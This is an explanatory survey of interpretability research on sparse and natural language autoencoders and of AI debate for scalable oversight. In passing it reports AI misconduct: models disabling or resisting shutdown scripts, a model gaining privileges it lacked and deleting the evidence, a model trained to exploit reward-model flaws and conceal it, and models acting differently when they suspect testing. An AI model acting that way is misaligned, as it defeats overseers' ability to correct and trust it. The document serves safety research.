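The penalty makes the SAE represent each activation with few features, but it also makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose one feature is present with a true strength of 1, and the SAE estimates its strength as *f*. Minimising (1 − *f*)² + λ*f* gives *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9, and any feature with a true strength below 0.1 is estimated as zero. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

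The penalty can also favour the wrong features. If "red" and "car" are features at right angles, each with strength 1, representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "red car" feature pointing halfway between them has strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.4λ. An SAE with spare capacity may therefore learn the combination as a single feature, even if the model treats colour and object separately. Researchers want to find the features the model uses, and the penalty is only a proxy for that goal.

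Bricken and colleagues also had a reason to avoid more powerful methods, which might recover information that is in the activations but that the model itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so they expected it to be about as good as those layers at extracting features.

### What the SAE papers showed

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, which they described as perhaps the simplest language model that nobody really understood. One of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activations. The resulting dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 features in the most detail.

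The team set three criteria for success. People should be able to say which inputs activate a feature, the feature's effect on the model's output should match that description, and the features together should account for a good part of what the layer does. Researchers can measure the third by replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. On this basis, the team argued that typical features were interpretable, and that several were specific units with their own causal effects that no single neuron matched. The checks on effects are stronger evidence than the descriptions, because the SAE was trained only on the activations, not on the features' effects on the output.

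The team found no satisfactory single metric for whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was working. In most of machine learning, researchers can check the error on a test set, but an SAE with lower reconstruction error might have features that nobody can understand. The team relied partly on its own impression that features became "sharper" with more training data.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had independently developed a similar method in 2023, using small open language models called Pythia. They reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by older techniques. They also found that, on the indirect-object task from the GPT-2 work, their features let them locate the information behind the model's choice more precisely. This second finding rests on a task rather than on how readable the features are, although the task is itself about interpreting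 a model.

In 2024 the companies applied the method to much larger models. Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity described dictionaries with millions of features for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other features seemed to relate to deception, flattery and insecure computer code. OpenAI trained SAEs of a similar scale on GPT-4, replacing the sparsity penalty, which shrinks feature activations, with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so that outside researchers wouldn't have to pay to train their own.

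The bridge demonstration persuaded many people, and it showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour. But researchers could already steer models with directions taken from a few contrasting prompts, so the result didn't establish that SAEs were the best tool for steering. OpenAI's study relied more on measurement, including how much worse the model's predictions became when it ran on the reconstructed activations. That tests whether the SAE is faithful to the model, not whether it helps someone catch a lie or remove a dangerous behaviour.

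Most of the excitement up to 2024 came from finding features that people could interpret and showing that those features affected the model's output. Few results compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a simple baseline on a practical safety task, and when researchers later did so, SAEs often performed worse.

### The case for interpretability

The people who built mechanistic interpretability expected it to make AI safer. Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into source code that a programmer can read. Developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. With something like source code, they might explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

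Neel Nanda collected 20 arguments for interpretability research in *A Long List of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. One was that interpretability might reveal general principles of how networks learn, which would help predict future systems. His example was induction heads, which form quite suddenly during training and so show that a model can gain an ability rapidly. Another was that auditors might detect deception by identifying what parts of a model do. Nanda thought this would require much less than a full audit, and he valued it partly as a fallback in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped.

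A more ambitious version is what Nanda called enumerative safety. Researchers would list all of a model's features and check whether any were related to dangerous abilities or intentions. If this worked, the list would include behaviour that no test had triggered. Superposition mattered so much to people who worried about takeover because researchers would have to separate a model's features before they could list them.

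Another argument for mechanistic interpretability is that models can work very differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a scale that wraps around, like hours on a clock. It used a method based on waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might, and researchers understood this method only after reverse engineering it. Someone who looked only for familiar procedures could have missed it.

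### The 2023 dispute

Segerie began *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* as a response to Nanda's list and then widened it to the whole field. He said he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion. The post came out shortly before the main SAE papers, though he already knew of Anthropic's plans and wasn't convinced by them.

He most often criticised enumerative safety. He argued that a feature is rarely dangerous in itself. A feature for guns, for example, may only let a network recognise a gun. The abilities that people worry about, such as hacking or knowing that one is an AI in a test, involve many ordinary features working together. The second ability might draw on features for the date, the location and what users want, and a model without those features would be much less useful. He added that other researchers had already labelled the neurons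 of image models automatically, and that this hadn't changed how anyone made such models safer.

This is a serious objection to inspecting features one at a time. It is weaker against the study of circuits, or how features combine, though Segerie replied that studying circuits was only the same plan restated. If a feature reliably became active when a model was lying, developers could still monitor it without deciding whether it was good or bad.

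Segerie also thought that detecting deception was far out of reach. He cited the researcher Evan Hubinger's list of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and he put the field at level two. Hubinger had also argued that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. The model might behave well simply because that seems a good policy while people are watching, and work out a different policy only when the situation changes.

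Segerie observed that interpretability usually explained model behaviour that researchers had already found, rather than predicting it. For example, researchers measured models' behaviour and noticed that the models suddenly learned to copy sequences, which induction heads then helped to explain. He knew of no clear case in which researchers had first discovered a new phenomenon by studying a network's internals.

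His broadest claim was that other methods would usually work better. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by prompting. He expected the first systems capable of serious harm to write out much of their reasoning, which would be easier to monitor than activations, and he wanted developers to keep that reasoning in plain English. He also worried that interpretability could speed up AI development or give people a false sense of control, and that it was drawing in too many newcomers. It had been the subject of 14 of 16 projects at one training programme in 2023.

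He thought some researchers should keep working in the field, and he found a few of its uses promising, such as locating a model's goal and redirecting it.

The main reply in the comments was that this was the wrong way to judge basic research, for much the same reason Ngo later gave when discussing Newton and Darwin. The commenter argued that researchers should look for deep problems where experiments give quick answers, and considered superposition and induction heads good examples. They also thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

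Segerie answered that this argument could justify any research, and that people still have to compare the difficulties of different agendas. Another commenter supported him with an example from superconductors. Understanding why a material superconducts doesn't tell engineers how to make a cheap one, and they may improve materials for years by trial and error without knowing why they work. Similarly, a correct account of how a network works might still leave the problem of building a safe one unsolved.

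Others questioned whether interpretability was the best route even to understanding. One commenter preferred to start from mathematical theories of how networks learn and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Another replied that interpretability had already found something such theories failed to predict. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its next move. This is probably the best answer to Segerie's complaint that the field only explains what people already know, though this finding doesn't make any system safer.

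Segerie and his critics disagreed partly because he asked what interpretability would do for safety in the time available, while they asked whether it was good science. The sequence from *Zoom In* to *Toy Models* supports the critics, since each paper left a definite problem that the next one took up. But in 2023 no one could point to a case where reverse engineering had caught a deceptive model.

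Later events have only partly supported Segerie's predictions. Monitoring models' written reasoning did become a research agenda of its own. But Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, although the experiment did not require a map of the model's features or circuits.

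## Negative results for sparse autoencoders and the split over interpretability, 2025 to 2026

Interpretability researchers had no list of the features a language model uses, so they couldn't check directly whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had found them. But if an SAE splits a model's activations into the concepts the model uses, it ought to help people classify texts, steer the model or catch misbehaviour better than simpler tools do. From early 2025 several groups tested this, and the SAEs usually did worse than the simpler tools.

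### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on Gemma 2, an open chat model. They wanted to detect requests with harmful intent, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE probes used only the strengths of between one and about 50 SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar prompts, but thought the SAE probes would hold up better on unfamiliar ones because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

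The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests from public datasets. The researchers added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests and made harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking only how many words a dangerous text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks and new types of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous text to be repeated in capitals.

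The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

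The team suspected that its SAEs lacked chat-specific features because it had trained them on ordinary text. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered scores by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs were discarding information that the probes needed to generalise.

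SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison may understate what SAEs contributed.

Smith and his co-authors could not tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs might have missed the right ones. The features might also have captured accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case using fewer features would not keep the accidental patterns out. In hindsight the team was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have done better. It stopped prioritising basic SAE research, but said that it would not have done so on this result alone and that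 other groups' findings had also influenced the decision.

### The same question on 113 datasets

One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), included two of the DeepMind researchers. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the group collected 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

A researcher who tries many SAEs on each task and reports the best test score will find some apparent successes by luck. To avoid this, the team compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with five standard methods and one with the same five plus SAE probes. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. If SAEs are useful, the second practitioner should do better on average.

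With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected little from SAEs in that setting, so it also tested harder ones. When examples were scarce or one class was rare, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve. Ordinary linear probes also outperformed SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and on eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training examples.

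One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the team translated the examples into French, the score dropped to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words rather than to the idea of a living room.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni's team showed how a weak baseline can create such an advantage. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the activation at the last token. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and the baselines still used only the last token, but on only 8.7% once the baselines could use the whole text too.

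An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept it should detect, whereas an SAE learns its features before anyone has chosen a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, so doing worse than ordinary probes at classification does not show that SAEs are useless for other tasks.

SAEs also did mostly poorly on other tasks. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares ways of steering Gemma models towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs were not competitive. Another group tried to make a model forget knowledge useful for biological weapons by fixing the related SAE features at set values, but this was less effective than existing methods. SAEs did beat other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text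 patterns, when there was little labelled data. Smith's team considered this task somewhat contrived, because "is a regular expression" is the sort of simple concept an SAE would capture.

### Features from random networks

These tests left open whether SAEs found real features that happened not to be useful. Thomas Heap and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt in January 2025. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights instead of learned ones, and the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models.

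Some of this structure probably came from the text, because even a random network gives different words different activations. A feature that responds only to one word would look perfectly interpretable. Heap's result means that a high interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They also gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which researchers never know for a real model.

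In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design found only three features out of 3,200.

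An SAE can explain so much with so few features because it finds the common ones. With the frequencies Korznikov's team used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. An SAE that found only those would reconstruct most activations fairly well but miss nearly all the rare features. This is worrying for anyone who wants to list a model's dangerous features, since those could well be rare.

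The team also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE random. In the strongest version, every feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The table compares scores for ordinary SAEs with those for partly random ones.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
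| Classifying texts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is weaker than the word "random" suggests, because the directions could still turn by about 37 degrees from their starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature originally at right angles to it, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal. When the team froze the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 0.58, and scores for editing facts fell from around 0.73 to about 0.6. Training therefore matters, but it improves scores on the standard measures less than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of those measures, not as a rejection of SAEs.

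### What SAEs were good for

SAEs worked best when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Its training included invented documents about a fake Oxford study of these flaws. Other researchers, who had not been told what the model was trained to do, used SAEs to help find out.

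Researchers also used SAEs to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. A closely related tool showed Claude Haiku 3.5 planning ahead when writing poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the next line. Few people would have thought to build a labelled dataset to look for either of these.

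The researchers' access to the training data seriously qualifies the hidden-goal result. That data included the suspicious documents, so Google DeepMind's team thought some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search through them. A later Anthropic study supports this suspicion, since its automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents and failed with one trained on data that left them out. SAEs might be much less help to an auditor looking for a goal that nobody wrote down.

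### Why Google DeepMind changed course

By December 2025 the DeepMind team, which had already given SAEs a lower priority, had also dropped complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It said the decision came largely from a lesson about measurement. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give a readable description of any activation, but it thought that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it had learned little about whether this was possible.

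During that time the researchers had mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error without using more features, and they succeeded. An SAE with no error would be wonderful but is probably unattainable, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what new things people could do with a slightly more accurate SAE. The researchers had learned more from the jailbreak test, because their prediction about something other than SAEs had turned out wrong.

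The DeepMind team came to use Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example of better research. In that audit, measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% once researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team said that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an idea as abstract as test awareness, but SAE features did no better than a direction taken from contrasting prompts.

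The team gave another example that did not involve a model's internals. While solving a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found the reasoning confused, because the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Another group found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

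Nanda's team still wanted people to study model internals, but as one method among several. It advised researchers who were following their curiosity to set a time limit, often two weeks, and then check whether what they had learned was useful for anything. The team had come to believe that networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy special rules. Interpretability had made progress in understanding the clear structure but very little in understanding the special rules.

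If that picture is right, partial understanding is enough for many jobs, such as finding out why a model keeps making the same mistake. Partial understanding is less reassuring to someone who fears a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity to misbehave arises, because the relevant computation might be in the messy part. The team conceded that it was technically giving up on complete reverse engineering. It did not ask other researchers to do the same, and its members disagreed about how much purely curiosity-driven work the field should keep.

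### The argument over ambition

Richard Ngo's objection in the comments went beyond interpretability. He thought his generation of safety researchers had settled for marginal improvements, and that much of the field was no longer trying to do work that could solve misalignment. In his view, MIRI and Christiano had at least known what real progress in understanding intelligence would feel like, and he feared that newcomers would give up that ideal before they knew what it was. He later clarified that most of this criticism was not aimed at Nanda's team, whose approach he considered more principled than the other work he had in mind.

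Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that Ngo was treating a disagreement as a loss of nerve. Shah said many people believe modest measures can reduce the risk substantially, and do not think everyone will die unless someone first understands intelligence from the ground up. Another participant said he didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but incremental work could still greatly reduce the danger.

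Someone else agreed with Ngo that curiosity leads to breakthroughs, but pointed out that it had also led to the AI progress they were all worried about. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers had set this aside for results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to make such a theory fit the past. His worry applies to interpretability too, since a team that has to show a better score every few weeks may stop asking questions that won't raise it.

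The DeepMind team replied that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Examples include uncovering a hidden goal and predicting an experiment's result before running it. This answers much of the objection, but not Ngo's point about discoveries that take longer than anyone's time limit.

The best evidence for his side comes from the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Jack Lindsey, who led that work at Anthropic, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not especially helpful during the research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. His group explores whatever seems interesting until it understands what is going on. DeepMind presented the audit as a model of pragmatic research, but the people who did it gave proxy tasks a smaller role. DeepMind's researchers thought Lindsey's group was unusually good at this kind of exploration and doubted that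 most readers could do the same.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the ambitious programme the same month. He argued that two models can behave identically even when only one is scheming, and that seeing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell them apart. He also thought the field was making measurable progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. His group had trained small language models with nearly all their connections set to zero, and found that the circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than those in ordinary models. This is a way to avoid tangled features during training, whereas SAEs try to untangle them afterwards. But the models were small and inefficient to train, so it isn't clear that a company could build a competitive model this way.

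Dan Hendrycks praised Nanda for writing openly about the change, since "most people pivot quietly", but said the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". However, it is fairly safe to predict that an ambitious scientific programme will fall short, and the particular results were much harder to foresee. Smith's team, which knew SAEs as well as anyone, had predicted the opposite of what it found. Someone who doubted interpretability in general would also have failed to predict the success of the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

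### Descriptions in plain English

In 2026 Anthropic put a good deal of effort into a different way of reading activations. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs had taught the company's researchers a lot but "don't speak for themselves", because someone still has to work out what the features mean. Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the study of 113 datasets, was one of the new method's three lead authors.

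*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and describes it in a few paragraphs of English. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The first copy receives more reward the closer *ĥ* is to *h*, and the second is trained on its reconstruction errors.

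This goal does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text, which was enough to reconstruct 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them barely worsened the reconstruction, so it probably did not rely on a code hidden in the wording.

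Anthropic used these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before anything in the text might have suggested it. This led the auditors to suspect that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. Interpretability had led them to an unknown fault in the training data, whereas critics had complained that it only explained behaviour after the fact.

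The auditors also looked for cases where Claude recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and marked the response if any token's description referred to a test. They marked more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. They also marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

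Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested. But in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail an engineer, they measured less awareness with the NLA than the model expressed in writing. The measure is probably better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

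Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the Haiku model with the hidden goal. Automated auditors with an NLA could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. The comparison was not quite even, because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model and so already contained what that model had learned about the invented Oxford study, whereas the SAE was trained on general text. A company auditing its own model could use the same advantage. When auditors could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

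The descriptions also contain many false statements. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they could read the text but had no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

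### Testing the new tools

By August, a group that included three members of the NLA team had given NLAs the kind of test that SAEs had failed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether interpretability tools help predict what a model will do when someone edits the prompt.

The researchers collected examples of odd behaviour in models' answers to ordinary user requests and ran experiments to find the causes. For example, the open model Gemma 3 gave the wrong output range for a function in a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. Its answer was 2 to 9, but the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

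Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this one would change the behaviour. In the baseline runs, it saw only the conversation. In others, it could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions or those of models from OpenAI and Google. An overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools did not help either.

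The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, an NLA's description stated that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that earlier audits may have made the tools look better than they are, because researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into those models. Their own test is also limited, because it concerns what the model would have done with a different prompt, and an activation recorded under the original prompt may not contain that information. Someone with access to the model could also run the edited prompt, so the task is mainly useful for measuring how good an explanation is.

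Two months later, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) offered some support for examining models' internals anyway. It argues that activations can show which internal representations carry the effect of an intervention, which a model's written reasoning may leave out. But it also reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reconstruct the model's behaviour more accurately. It analyses only one intervention in one setting.

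An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why a good reconstruction can come with a bad explanation. In each of 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent copies of the true account with one to four claims made false, it picked the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description that says a passage is about Korean history may be enough to tell its activation from others, even if it names the wrong king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from explaining it, and argues that people should be able to verify an interpretation.

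In November, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing published results on what happens during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on facts that it seems to pick up from a text but can't report, such as a writer's native language or when a book was written. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information that asking the model did not. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA would have less room to help on the same test with a model of that size.

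Every score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the methods Qwen used to solve maths problems. Scores for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat, which fits Karvonen's finding about prompt edits. Bazzani and Mossing think longer training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help reconstruct the activation.

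Letting the NLA use several layers and earlier parts of the text improved most of the scores. A short final training stage that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs on newer models. In training transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, NLA outputs suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it did not have, then deleted the evidence. An NLA described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing recommend that developers test NLAs on many tasks that resemble real audits, because a change that raises one score can leave another flat or lower it.

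## The return of debate and the newer agendas, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 debate experiments no longer needed people to stand in for AI debaters, because models such as GPT-4 could write several paragraphs defending an answer. Companies were also training chat models on human ratings, which gave researchers a more immediate reason to want better judges. Raters who can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one will reward both, so the model learns to give answers that sound right whether or not they are true.

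### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) still used people in their main experiment because they wanted the most skilled debaters they could get. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. A judge had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or continue. A judge who gave the right answer probability *p* after *t* extra rounds scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, so an immediate 50–50 guess scored −1 and each extra round lowered the score by 0.05.

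The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where nobody challenges the model. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

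Debate had no detectable advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges questioning a single GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent helps little when the judge can already spot false arguments. Judges' average scores with GPT-4 were also below −1, so they would have scored higher by guessing at the start.

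In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used newer models to produce better arguments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Both studies took their questions from the same collection, and the table gives the judges' accuracy in each.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
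|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan's team also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This matters because training would push debaters to become more persuasive. The team had only selected persuasive arguments, not trained models to produce them, but Samuel Arnesen and colleagues later trained a Llama model to win debates and found the same pattern.

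In all these experiments, however, the judge could not read the story, so a debate could help by showing the judge the right passages, even if it did nothing to expose bad reasoning. Model judges reached 76% accuracy through debate, while a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

### Debates without hidden information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of varying ability. In most tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, judges usually did better with a debate than without one, but they did best when they could read the article themselves.

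Results were mixed on text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, such as maths, logic and science questions. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than when it answered alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The small Gemma 7B did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Adding debate rounds had no significant effect. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton's team considered consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

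The team's results were more encouraging in cases where the expert defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a lone consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the expert had an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. That could be useful in training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

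In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the results on tasks without hidden information "a little bit disappointing". He thought models were not yet very good at judging or debating, and that debate might need as much investment as companies put into training on human ratings. He also rejected the claim that solving debate would solve alignment. People's instructions can differ from what they want, which can differ from what they would want after more thought. A judge who sees only the instruction and the result can't correct for either difference.

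OpenAI had meanwhile tried training a strong model without strengthening its weaker supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines weak-to-strong generalisation as the question of whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform that weaker model. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when they used a method that encouraged it to favour its own confident answers.

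Researchers measure success by how much training closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the supervisor's labels, training has closed two-thirds of the gap. This can work because the strong model already knows a lot about the task and needs only a rough idea of what people want. But the model can also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and people would have trouble telling whether it had on tasks nobody can check. Debate, by contrast, tries to improve the labels.

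### Debate with realistic computing power

The theory of debate also had to change. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano had shown how a liar could hide an error that an honest opponent could not find. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras considered debaters with limited computing power. The debaters write out their reasoning in steps that a person could check, and the person has to judge only one disputed step. The three proved that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. But the method works only if models can write out all of their reasoning in a form that careful people could verify, which may be impossible when a model reaches a conclusion by something closer to intuition.

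In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to keep debates short without letting liars hide errors. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and the process continues until a person can judge the remaining question.

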